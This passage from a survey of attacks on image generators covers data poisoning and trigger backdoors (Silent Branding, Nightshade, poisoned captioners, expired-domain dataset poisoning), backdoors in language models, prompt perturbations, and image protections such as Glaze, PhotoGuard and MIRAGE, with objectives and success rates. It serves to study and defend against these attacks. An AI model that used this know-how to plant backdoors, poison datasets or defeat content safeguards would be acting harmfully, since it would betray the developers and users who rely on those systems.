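Jang and colleagues tested two settings. One used high-quality pictures from the image generator Midjourney, a dataset people use to improve a model in general. The other used a set of tarot cards, which people use to teach a model an artistic style. The results below are averages over eight invented logos.

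| Training pictures with the logo | Outputs with the logo, Midjourney set | Outputs with the logo, tarot set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

In every case, the logo appeared in the outputs only about half as often as in the training pictures. This makes the attack a concern for small shared datasets but a poor way to poison web crawls. If the same proportion held with the logo in 0.01% of the training pictures, it would appear in about one output in 20,000.

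The attack needs far fewer pictures when it uses a trigger. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, a poison rate of 5% gave a success rate of 48.5% on prompts for backpacks. Adding the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of poisoned pictures worked almost as well, at 45.5%. At a poison rate of 1%, the success rates were only 8.5% for backpacks and 6.5% for the phrase. Concept sparsity probably explains the backpack result at 5%, since 5% of a whole dataset can be a large share of the pictures that show a backpack.

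Participants looked at 25 altered images, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals, and judged whether each was suitable for training. They rejected few of the altered images, although they easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted in at random places. GPT-4o rejected slightly more altered images than the participants did, but it rejected almost as many originals. Participants who saw a reference logo also confirmed that it was present in the outputs the automatic detector had counted as successes.

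The fine-tuned models also showed no obvious sign of the attack. Their CLIP score was 0.313, compared with 0.314 for a model trained on the original pictures. The attack also worked on FLUX, which uses a diffusion transformer, though less often. When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 23.9% of outputs in the Midjourney setting and 33.9% in the tarot setting.

However, the repetition that makes the attack work can also reveal it. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked about the set, it could identify the recurring logo. They left a more efficient way of checking whole datasets to future work.

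### Planting a trigger with data alone

Most of the backdoors in the previous sections depend on a special loss or direct changes to the weights. *Token by Token, Compromised* shows that poisoned training pairs alone can plant a backdoor, at least in Liquid and Janus-Pro, two generators that each produce text and images with one shared network. The attack fine-tunes both models with the ordinary loss on 100 poisoned pairs mixed with 9,900 clean ones. Each poisoned pair has a symbol in the picture and the trigger in the caption.

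With "proud" as the trigger and a rainbow flag as the target, the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time on Liquid and 86.0% on Janus-Pro. With "smart" as the trigger and an invented pear logo, the rates were 34.4% and 40.4%. The target appeared in at most 2% of images when the trigger was absent. Attackers who controlled the training did no better with "proud" and the rainbow flag, succeeding 58.4% of the time on Liquid and 40.6% on Janus-Pro.

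The same paper extends the attack to the text that follows an image. Some poisoned pairs train the model to draw the flag when the prompt contains "proud", and others train it to write the attacker's message after an image containing the flag. Because the model processes the image it generated before it continues the text, the trigger word sets off both behaviors. On Janus-Pro, the image and the text were both poisoned in 63.1% of cases on average. When the researchers instead linked the trigger word directly to the message, the combined rate for "proud" fell from 90.3% to 22.7%, so the image is an important step in the attack.

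SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that Wang, Shen and colleagues published in 2024, makes a model reproduce a copyrighted image. According to Jang and colleagues, it spreads segments of the image across several training examples. For a cartoon character with a striped hat, a red scarf and yellow boots, one poisoned picture might show the hat in a street scene, another the scarf on a chair, and a third the boots in a garden, each with a caption that describes the piece. No single picture looks like the character, so a check for copies of protected images is unlikely to flag them. A prompt that combines the descriptions then leads the model to put the pieces together.

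*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* describes an attack that relies on the model's ability to combine things it has learned separately. The same ability makes generators useful, so better models should be easier to attack in this way.

### What it costs to get into a dataset

All these experiments put the poisoned pictures straight into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether a real attacker could get them there. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

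Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar list (about 70,000). With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures in each of the ten datasets they studied. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. In 2023, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

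An attacker who cheaply buys domains hosting 40,000 training images may still not control the 100 images of one concept that Nightshade needed. If a concept appears in 0.04% of captions, a random selection of 40,000 images includes only about 16 of it. The attacker can do better by choosing domains whose captions mention the concept, but those domains may cost more.

The attacker also cannot change the captions, so they cannot plant an unusual trigger word, but the other attacks remain possible. A web address with a caption about a dog can return a photograph of a cat, or a Nightshade picture of a dog. The dataset makers' checks on the original picture do not cover the replacement, so developers need to filter the images again after downloading them.

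Carlini and colleagues recommended that the makers of a dataset publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, for every picture. A developer's software can then reject any file that has changed. The makers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. Checking the hashes stops the domain attack, but it also discards pictures that someone has merely resized or recompressed. It does not protect against a picture poisoned before the dataset's makers first found it.

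### Does the number needed grow with the dataset?

Research on language models suggests that larger datasets may offer less protection against poisoning than one would expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

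No equivalent test on image generators appears to exist. It would require training several generators of different sizes from scratch, using more clean data for larger models but the same number of poisoned images for each. In most of the experiments on image generators above, researchers continued training an existing model on a dataset of fixed size.

The nearest parallel is *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks the training of CLIP. The paper enlarged the dataset while keeping the poison rate constant. The attack success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. For attacks on a single image, it levelled off at 35 poisoned examples. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, although CLIP matches images with text and does not generate them.

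Nightshade's results seem to contradict this, because the number of poisoned pictures it needed grew with the amount of related clean data. The difference is probably in how much clean data counteracts the poison. Hardly any clean document contains Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase, so adding clean text does not teach the model anything different about it. Clean pictures of dogs do counteract a poisoned picture of a dog, and a larger dataset has more of them. If this is right, a constant number of pictures might be enough to plant a rare trigger in an image generator, while the number needed to corrupt a common word would keep rising as the dataset grows. Nobody has tested this directly.

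In experiments on language models, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anyone who inherits a poisoned model may find nothing by testing it on ordinary prompts. In the main test of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), language models poisoned during their first stage of training never produced the attacker's output on clean prompts after the later stages.

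### New captions

Many developers now discard the captions that come with web images and have a vision-language model write new ones. They do this because web captions are often poor, but it is also a strong defence against crude poison. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators, ten of which had public information about their training data. Among those ten, every model since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used model-written captions.

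If a captioning model rewrites the training captions, a cat photograph labelled "dog" is relabelled "cat" and becomes a normal training example. Recaptioning should also remove most triggers that an attacker has put in captions, because the model is unlikely to add a word like "proud" to the caption of a bus shelter. It does not help against Nightshade, because the poisoned picture shows a dog and "dog" is the correct caption. It may not stop Silent Branding either. If the new caption omits the logo, nothing changes, and if it describes the logo, users who ask for something similar may get the attacker's version.

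Wu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can turn the captioner itself into the source of the wrong labels. Take a photograph of a statue, x_r, and one of a cat, x_t. The attacker looks for a small perturbation of the statue that solves

minimise over δ: Dist(φ(x_r + δ), φ(x_t))

where φ is the captioner's image encoder. The captioner then describes the statue as a cat, and the developer's own software has produced a mislabelled pair. The formula is almost the same as Nightshade's, but the perturbation aims at the captioner's encoder instead of the generator's. The attacker therefore does not need to know which generator will learn from the picture.

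Three public captioners gave the intended wrong caption to between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures, depending mainly on the dataset. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 successfully mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts. A classifier failed to recognise the prompted concept in 94% to 99% of the images these generators produced, compared with 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. With 25 poisoned pictures per concept instead of 125, the failure rate was 58%.

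These success rates come from tests in which a quarter of the training data was poisoned, a share no developer would expect in a web crawl. The tests also counted an image as a success whenever the classifier failed to find the requested concept, even if the image didn't show what the attacker wanted. The results are strong evidence that pictures mislabelled by a fooled captioner work at least about as well as pictures mislabelled by hand, but weaker evidence of how many an attacker would need in practice.

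The attack also affects commercial captioners whose weights are secret. A version designed to carry over to unknown models fooled Microsoft's captioner 42% of the time and Google's 45%. Wu and colleagues reported this to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact.

### Filters and what they cost

A developer can also try to remove the poisoned pairs before training. Wu and colleagues tested four filters on pictures that fool the captioner, setting each filter's threshold so that it wrongly discarded 5% of the clean pairs.

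| What the filter measures | Poisoned pairs removed |
| --- | --- |
| Image quality | 6% |
| Quality of the caption's language | 1% |
| The generator's training loss | 45% |
| Match between image and caption, according to CLIP | 100% |

The CLIP filter, which many developers already use, worked well at first but caught only 6% of the pictures that the researchers designed to get past it. Compressing the pictures before captioning them also reduced the share of wrong captions to zero at first, but only to 89% once the attacker had prepared for it. These checks are still useful against careless attackers, because evading them requires knowing or guessing what the developer does. Shan and colleagues found that neither filtering nor new captions gave adequate protection against Nightshade's pictures, which match their captions.

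Purification is a stronger defence, but it is slow and lowers picture quality. It uses a diffusion model to add noise to each picture and remove it again, which also removes most perturbations. This cut the share of wrong captions to 1.7%, even against the prepared attacker. It also blurred the clean pictures so much that their captions got worse, and a normal quality filter would then have discarded more than a quarter of the dataset. Purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics card. At that speed, 600 million pictures would take one card more than 850 years. A large company could spread the work over thousands of faster cards, but the pictures would still lose quality.

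Using several captioners helps only partly. With three captioners and a fairly random choice among their captions, 38% of the poisoned pictures still received the wrong caption, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. Always choosing the caption that CLIP rated highest was a worse defence, because the attacker had optimised the pictures for that score.

*Token by Token, Compromised* offers a less demanding defence for generators that learn both to generate images and to caption them. If the developer trains on every image-text pair in both directions, the model has to learn to produce both the trigger caption and the attacker's message from the same poisoned image, and these two targets conflict. For the trigger "freedom" on Liquid, this cut the attack's combined success rate from 57.2% to 2.4%. The defence breaks the link between image and text, but the backdoor in the images may remain.

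Manual curation is the oldest defense, and it is realistic for a few thousand images but not for hundreds of millions. Jang and colleagues found that it can also fail on small sets if people judge each image separately. Curators of shared datasets would do better to look for features that recur across images but are not mentioned in the captions. Knowing where the images came from also helps, because it is harder for strangers to add images to licensed archives than to the open web.

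### Poison as a deterrent

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade mainly as a last defence for artists whose pictures end up in training sets even though they have asked developers to leave them out. Developers can easily ignore such requests. But if enough artists poison their pictures, a developer who ignores the requests risks damaging the model, and may find it cheaper to respect them or pay for a licence.

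According to this argument, poisoning only has to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use than licensed ones, even if it sometimes fails. Wu and colleagues' results give this some support, since the defences that worked best needed a lot of computing time or good data. Even a filter that recognises poisoned pictures can serve the artist's purpose, because the model does not learn from pictures the developer throws away.

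Poisoning fails as a deterrent if developers can easily clean the pictures and use them anyway. It is also a weaker deterrent if they can detect poisoned pictures without discarding much data they want. LightShed, a later tool, can detect pictures poisoned with Nightshade. Developers can apply each new defence to every picture they have already downloaded, and artists cannot update those copies. Poisoning new pictures also has no effect on older models and datasets.

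Critics also object that poisoning harms people other than its intended targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes data poisoning as both a form of protest and a security concern, and warns of collateral damage. A poisoned picture affects anyone who trains on it, including a university group or a small open project that never saw the artist's request. The damage then reaches the people who use their models. Pictures that fool captioning models could also cause harm outside image generation, for example by giving a blind reader the wrong description of a photograph.

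The strength of this objection depends on the method and how the artist uses it. Nightshade's perturbation leaves captions correct, so it mostly affects people who train generators. An artist who states clearly that the pictures are not for training has given fair warning, unlike someone who buys expired domains and replaces other people's pictures. None of these studies measured whether poisoning has led any developer to license more pictures or honour more requests, so the case for it as a deterrent rests on the damage measured in laboratories.

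## Altered prompts and altered source images

A poisoned picture takes effect only when someone trains a model on it. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and alter the prompt or picture it receives. Most researchers who work on prompts study how small a change can spoil the result. The person altering a picture is often a photographer or artist who wants other people's tools to fail on it.

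### Spelling mistakes

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, tested Stable Diffusion with three kinds of mistake. In the prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", a typing error might turn "red" into "rde", a look-alike error might turn "on" into "0n", and a sound-alike error might turn "red" into "read". They searched for the altered prompt c′ that changes the images most:

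maximise over c′: D(p(x|c′), p(x|c)), with a limit on the distance between c′ and c

Here p(x|c) is the distribution of images that the model generates for prompt c. Nobody can write this distribution down, so the attack compares two batches of images instead. One of the measures is

D = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2·(average similarity between the batches)

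If the images within each batch have an average similarity of 0.8 and the similarity between the batches is also 0.8, D is 0 and the mistake has made no difference. If the similarity between the batches falls to 0.5, D rises to 0.6.

The search needs only the finished images. It first leaves out each word of the prompt in turn to find which words matter most. It then tries five random misspellings of the most important word, keeps the one with the largest D, and moves on to the next word if the images have not changed enough. On average, it generated images for 12 to 21 versions of each prompt.

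Human judges then rated how well the images fitted the original prompt. The attack counted as a success if the rating fell by more than one point, which happened for 70% to 86% of prompts, depending on the prompt source and the type of error. Typing and look-alike errors needed about one to three character edits per prompt, and sound-alike errors needed four to six. Look-alike errors did the most damage for a given number of altered words.

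These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary typing mistakes ruin images, even though the paper calls its attacks "real-world". The mistakes are realistic, but the search picks the most harmful ones. If one misspelling in twenty ruins an image, the search will often find it, while most people who mistype the prompt will still get what they wanted. Gao and colleagues also tested random mistakes as a baseline, and these lowered the match between image and prompt much more slowly. *ProTIP* (2024), a method for verifying robustness, distinguishes how bad the worst small change is from how likely a random one is to cause a failure.

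A Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one can spoil the image a clean model generates, so a strange image is not enough to show that a text encoder has a backdoor. A backdoor produces the same attacker-chosen target from many different prompts.

### Making the subject disappear

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM). The attack keeps the word for the requested subject and replaces or adds words around it until a classifier no longer recognises the subject in the image.

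ATM uses gradients, which need quantities that change smoothly, whereas a prompt contains either one word or another. ATM therefore learns a score ω_(k,i) for every vocabulary word i at every position k that it may change, and converts the scores into shares:

p_(k,i) = exp((ω_(k,i) + g_(k,i))/τ) / Σ over j: exp((ω_(k,j) + g_(k,j))/τ)

Here g is random noise that makes the search try different words, and τ is a temperature. The text encoder receives a mixture of word vectors in these shares. If there are only two possible words and their scores, including noise, are 2 and 1, then the shares are 73% and 27% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 the first word's share is 99.995%, so the mixture is practically a single word, but the shares still change smoothly with the scores.

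ATM generates an image from the mixture, classifies it, and adjusts the scores to reduce

L = max(0, h_y − max over i≠y: h_i + κ)

where h_i is the classifier's score for class i and y is the requested subject. The loss reaches zero once some other class beats y by the margin κ. Two more terms penalise clumsy wording and changes of meaning. After 100 steps, ATM draws 100 candidate prompts from the learned shares and keeps those that work.

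Du and colleagues tried this on 1,000 subjects, with short prompts ("A photo of...") and longer descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. The last column below gives the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the original and altered prompts.

| Prompts | Method | Success rate | Similarity to the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Random changes | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random changes | 41.4% | 0.94 |
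| Long | ATM, 50 search steps | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| Long | ATM, 100 search steps | 81.2% | 0.84 |

For short prompts, random changes do almost as well as the search, so the result is less impressive than it looks. For long prompts, the usual comparison of 81.2% for the search with 41.4% for random changes favors the search, because the random method changed the prompts less. The 50-step version of the search is a better test because it stayed closer to the original prompts than the random changes did. It still succeeded far more often, so the search clearly finds weak points that random changes miss.

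The absolute rates are harder to interpret because the main table gives no failure rate for unaltered prompts, and a classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes makes mistakes even on good images. FID rose from about 18 to 30, although the paper says that ATM does not compromise image quality. Part of that rise probably reflects the missing subjects rather than worse-looking images.

### Four weaknesses

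By examining the prompts that worked, Du and colleagues identified four reasons why a subject disappears.

Some subjects take shape earlier in the denoising process than others. The researchers measured how similar the image at each step was to the final one, and defined a subject's generation speed as the rate at which this similarity grows. When a prompt names two subjects, the faster one can determine the outline of the image and leave no room for the slower one. After ATM replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain, the model drew the bird and no mountain.

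Subjects with similar outlines can also merge. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test whether the similar outlines were responsible, the researchers began generating an image of a salmon, then switched early in the process to a prompt for a feather. The model turned the salmon's outline into a feather. When they switched to "magician" instead, no magician appeared, presumably because the early outline didn't suit one.

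The third weakness is ambiguity. "A photo of a bat" usually gives the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" gives a baseball bat. A map of the word's influence on the image showed that "bat" produced the baseball bat, so the model had used the word's other meaning rather than ignoring it.

Word order also affects the image. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. These edits are weak evidence on their own because they also remove different information. The researchers therefore asked for a cat, a pistol and clogs in different orders, and again got different results, although the prompts should mean the same thing to a person.

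Only some of these are faults in the model. A person who reads "a bat and a ball" would probably also think of baseball, so an image of a baseball bat is a reasonable response to the altered prompt. The mountain's disappearance is a failure, because the prompt still mentions one. ATM's success rate includes both kinds of case.

### Do newer generators have the same problem?

Du and colleagues reported that some of their prompts also affected DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and Gao and colleagues showed examples on DALL-E 2. Both groups obtained their main results on Stable Diffusion, and later work has continued to use it. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which also targets Stable Diffusion, searches for harmful changes without using gradients and reports better results than earlier attacks on both short and long prompts. There seem to be no comparable measurements on generators released in 2025 or 2026.

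Whether the results carry over depends on where the weakness lies. *CAHS-Attack* blames mainly the CLIP text encoder. An attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes, supports this. It adds five characters to a prompt and chooses them to minimise

cos(E(altered prompt), E(original prompt))

where E is the text encoder. It never has to run the denoising network, and the images still change substantially. Gao and colleagues concluded instead that attacks aimed at the denoising process do more damage for the same change in the prompt's vector. However, the paper describes the slopes behind this conclusion in two contradictory ways, so the case for CLIP is stronger.

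If CLIP is the main cause of these failures, generators that read prompts with a large language model should handle misspellings better, because the language model's training text contains plenty of them. One subject in a prompt might still crowd out another, since that depends more on the denoising network. Neither guess has been tested.

Prompts can also defeat content filters. In October 2026, security researchers found that current OpenAI and Google generators would produce nude images despite their safeguards, according to *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), an Ars Technica story carried by gen-ai.news.

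### Spoiling an edit

An image editor has to encode the source picture before it can change it, and this gives the picture's owner an opportunity. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, presented PhotoGuard, which perturbs a photograph so that diffusion models fail to edit it realistically. The simpler version, the encoder attack, solves

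minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with no pixel value changed by more than 16/255

Here x is the photograph, E is now the generator's image encoder, and z_target is a latent that the owner chooses, such as the latent of a plain grey image. The limit of 16/255 is about 6% of the brightness range. In this case, the method takes 200 of the small signed steps used in the classic attack on classifiers and clips δ to the limit after each one.

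A change this small can be enough because the encoder compresses the picture heavily. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns 48 pixel values into each latent number on average, so the owner can combine many small pixel adjustments to move each latent number. A person still sees the photograph, but the denoising network starts from something close to a grey rectangle.

The encoder attack leaves the prompt's influence intact. When Salman and colleagues protected a photograph of two men at a tennis match and asked for a wedding, the model still drew men in wedding suits, though with visible faults. Their stronger version, the diffusion attack, aims at the finished image:

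minimise over δ: ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², with the same limit

where f is the whole editing process, including the prompt. With this perturbation, the wedding suits disappeared as well. The computation is much heavier, because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Even a graphics card with 40 GB of memory could not hold all of them, so the researchers used only a few.

One test with Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals. A higher FID means that protection changed the edits more, which is what the owner wants. Random noise gave an FID of 82.6, well below the 130.6 and 167.6 given by two protective perturbations of the same strength, the encoder attack and the diffusion attack.

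For each picture, the researchers first found a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then used the same seed for the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but someone who wants to misuse the picture can try other seeds until one works.

Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, filters or rotation might disable the protection. Two months later, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that ordinary JPEG compression was enough to make PhotoGuard's pictures editable again. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which makes up much of the perturbation.

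### Spoiling an imitation

PhotoGuard disrupts a model that is already trained, while Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth disrupt fine-tuning, in which someone teaches a generator an artist's style or a person's face from a few pictures.

*Glaze* (2023) describes a "cloak" that makes a model learn the wrong style. According to Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the tool first picks a target style that differs from the artist's, but not so much that the perturbation would become obvious. It then redraws the artwork x in that style, which gives x_T, and moves the original towards it:

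minimise over δ: Dist(F(x + δ), F(x_T)), with a limit on the visible change

where F extracts the features that represent style. Nightshade uses the same kind of objective with a different object in place of a different style. If a charcoal artist's pictures have the features of an oil painting, a model fine-tuned on them should produce something like oil paintings when a user asks for that artist's work.

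*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) protects people from fake pictures made with DreamBooth, the personalisation method that fine-tunes the denoising network. It attacks that network's training loss:

maximise over δ: E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent of the perturbed photograph and c is the encoded prompt. Someone who fine-tunes on such photographs makes the network fit patterns that have nothing to do with the face, and gets poor portraits.

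The protection assumes that every available photograph carries the perturbation. It still worked when two of the four training photographs were clean, but it weakened as the clean share grew. This is a serious limitation because most people already have unprotected pictures online. In response, the paper suggests that social media platforms could protect all uploads, with support from lawmakers.

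### Testing Glaze on people who can fight back

The makers of Glaze reported that imitation succeeded in 6% of cases with protected art and 96% with unprotected art. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested what happens when the imitator makes some effort. They protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a similar tool called Mist, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures from each artist.

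Human judges then compared pairs of images, one from a model trained on an artist's protected work and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the image from the model trained on protected work. A rate of 50% means the protection has no visible effect, and a rate near 0% means it works very well.

Glaze did poorly even when no one tried to defeat it. With a standard fine-tuning program slightly different from the one used in Glaze's own evaluation, judges preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time. Simple processing weakened all three tools further. The most effective method added noise to each picture and ran it through a public upscaling model trained to remove noise. Its median success rate was above 40% for every tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary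 ones (43.5%), which answers an objection that Glaze's makers had raised against an earlier removal method.

Hönig and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that their best methods gave results indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. The 40% figure means that judges still preferred the unprotected version 60% of the time, so a little of the protection survived. The claim rests on comparing the best of four images, each made with a different method, with a single imitation of unprotected art. If all five images were equally good on average, the best of the four would win 80% of the time, so winning more than 50% does not show that the protection had no effect.

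Their practical conclusion still holds. Artists use Glaze to make imitations fail, but an imitation that narrowly loses to an ordinary one is still good enough to sell. The judges were online workers rather than artists, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part. Artists might notice more differences, but potential customers are more like the judges.

The makers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Version 2.0, which they released after the user study ended, did not. The update helps protect new pictures, but not the ones artists had already published.

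### Learning what the protection looks like

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took a more systematic approach. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, so anyone can run them on thousands of pictures and collect examples of the perturbations. LightShed trains a network on such examples to output only the perturbation and ignore the picture underneath. For a protected image x, the network estimates the perturbation δ̂, and LightShed subtracts it:

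x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed also uses this estimate to detect protected images. The network should output almost nothing for an ordinary image and a distinct pattern for a protected one, so LightShed measures how much information the output contains and flags the image if that exceeds a threshold.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms on clean ones, and it effectively removed the perturbations. It also worked on Glaze, and a single network could recognise several kinds of protection. Developers can therefore clean poisoned pictures and train on them, which makes Nightshade a weaker deterrent.

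Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade, unlike random noise, have a regular structure that follows the content of the picture. This helps explain why they are so easy to detect. Applying both tools to the same picture made the structure easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may make the picture more conspicuous.

A less regular perturbation might be harder to recognise, but any protection tool available to artists is also available to people who want training examples for a tool like LightShed. Better mathematics may not solve that problem. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed team's website. The team shares its code only on request and for research, and says it wants to "co-evolve defenses" with the artistic community. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that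 artists who use protection tools are still at risk.

Removing a perturbation no longer takes a specialised tool either. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary image-to-image models can do it when a user asks for a cleaner picture. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this worked better than the specialised attacks. As image editors improve, they also become better at removing the protections meant to stop them.

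### Turning the content filter into a shield

PhotoGuard needs the weights of the model it disrupts, and the weights of the strongest current editors are secret. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the filter that checks a picture before the service edits it. Its perturbation makes the filter classify an innocent photograph as prohibited content and block every edit.

They had no access to the filters, so they used eight public models as stand-ins and solved

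maximise over δ: Σ over i: φ_i(x + δ, T), with no pixel value changed by more than 16/255

where φ_i is the average similarity, according to model i, between the photograph and a set T of prohibited examples. A perturbation that works on many models at once is more likely to work on an unknown one. Protecting one large picture took 15 minutes on a graphics card.

The first two rows below cover 148 pictures. The other rows cover 48 pictures of people, and all three services refused to edit any of these when they were unprocessed. The PhotoGuard figures are the share of edits that failed according to an AI judge, while the MIRAGE figures are the share that the service refused.

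| Protection and opponent | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard (diffusion attack), no countermeasure | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| MIRAGE, no countermeasure | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| MIRAGE, JPEG compression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MIRAGE, cropped and sharpened as on social media | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| MIRAGE, cleaned with a public diffusion model | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
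| MIRAGE, opponent computes a counter-perturbation | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

PhotoGuard, computed on an open model, is practically useless against these services. Few edits failed, and some of those failures may have been unrelated to the protection. MIRAGE works much better and survives most of the changes an image undergoes as it is shared online, which earlier protections often did not.

It fails against an opponent who knows how it works and has the skill to reverse it. On GPT-Image-2, such an opponent often damaged the picture too. If edits in which the person no longer looked the same also count as protected, the protection rate on GPT-Image-2 rises from 8.3% to 47.9%, but the rate on the other two services stays below 15%. An opponent can also avoid the filter by using an editor on their own computer. Nasery and colleagues tried adding PhotoGuard's objective to guard against one known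 local model, with promising but preliminary results.

Stronger perturbations protect images better but can leave visible marks. With a limit of 4/255 instead of 16/255, the services refused only 17% to 50% of the edits. A social network might also mistake a protected image for prohibited content, and could then remove it or penalise the owner's account, but the experiments did not test this.

Nasery and colleagues argue that companies' incentives favour the owner, because a company would rather refuse a harmless edit than allow a harmful one. This is plausible for now, but a company that makes its filter harder to fool, to block harmful pictures, would probably also make it better at recognising harmless ones. MIRAGE therefore depends on a flaw that companies have good reasons to fix. Its success rate on Grok fluctuated within a single month, perhaps because of an unannounced update.

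### One chance to protect, many chances to remove

As with Nightshade, owners can't update the copies of a picture that other people have already saved, so a removal method invented years later can still work on them. Uploading a better-protected version doesn't help much, because the old one may survive in an archive. Hönig and colleagues consider this an inherent limit of protection tools in general.

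Suppose each new removal method has a 10% chance of defeating a given perturbation, independently of the others. After 20 methods, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The real chances are unknown and the methods are not independent, but the chance that at least one has succeeded cannot fall as more methods are tried. Someone attacking a classifier is in the reverse position, because they see the finished model and can keep trying new perturbations until one works.

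This matters less if the harm has to happen quickly or the person responsible won't make much effort. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate this afternoon may give up when an editing service refuses the photograph. An artist's style keeps its value for decades, and an imitator who hopes to earn money from it has a reason to look for a way to remove the protection. A tool can be worth using on a private photograph but inadequate for an artist's portfolio. It can even do harm if it persuades an artist to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

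Salman and colleagues proposed that developers offer a service that protects pictures against their own models, and train each new model to respond to the old perturbations as well. This would be a deliberate backdoor, with the perturbation as the trigger and a spoiled edit as the target. It would keep old pictures protected against new models from companies that cooperate, but not against new methods of removing the perturbation, because a removed trigger cannot activate the backdoor.

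## What a compromised generator can be made to produce

Researchers have used backdoors to make image generators advertise brands, depict groups of people in a chosen way and draw things that a developer had tried to remove. The harm depends largely on who enters the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary word, the attacker can reach strangers who use it unknowingly. If only the attacker knows the trigger, they can secretly get what they want from a model that other people believe is safe.

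### A logo on the coffee cup

*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical fast-food company that pays a technology company to show its brand whenever a user asks for a burger. The researchers linked "burger" to McDonald's, "coffee" to Starbucks and "drink" to Coca-Cola. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee still gets a picture of one, but there is a good chance it carries a Starbucks logo.

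Vice and colleagues tested three versions of a backdoor that inserts brands into generated images. The first changes no weights. After the prompt has been converted to tokens, a few lines of code add the brand's token or replace the trigger's token with it. The second version fine-tunes the text encoder and the third fine-tunes the denoising network, both on 250 photographs of each brand. The researchers then generated about 21,000 images with three generators, using everyday captions as prompts.

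A classifier labeled each image as showing the ordinary object, the branded one or neither, and a captioning model generated a free-form caption. Each cell below gives the share of images the classifier labeled as branded, then the share whose caption named the brand.

| What the attacker changed | Stable Diffusion | Kandinsky | DeepFloyd-IF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-handling code | 47% / 12% | 70% / 20% | 88% / 34% |
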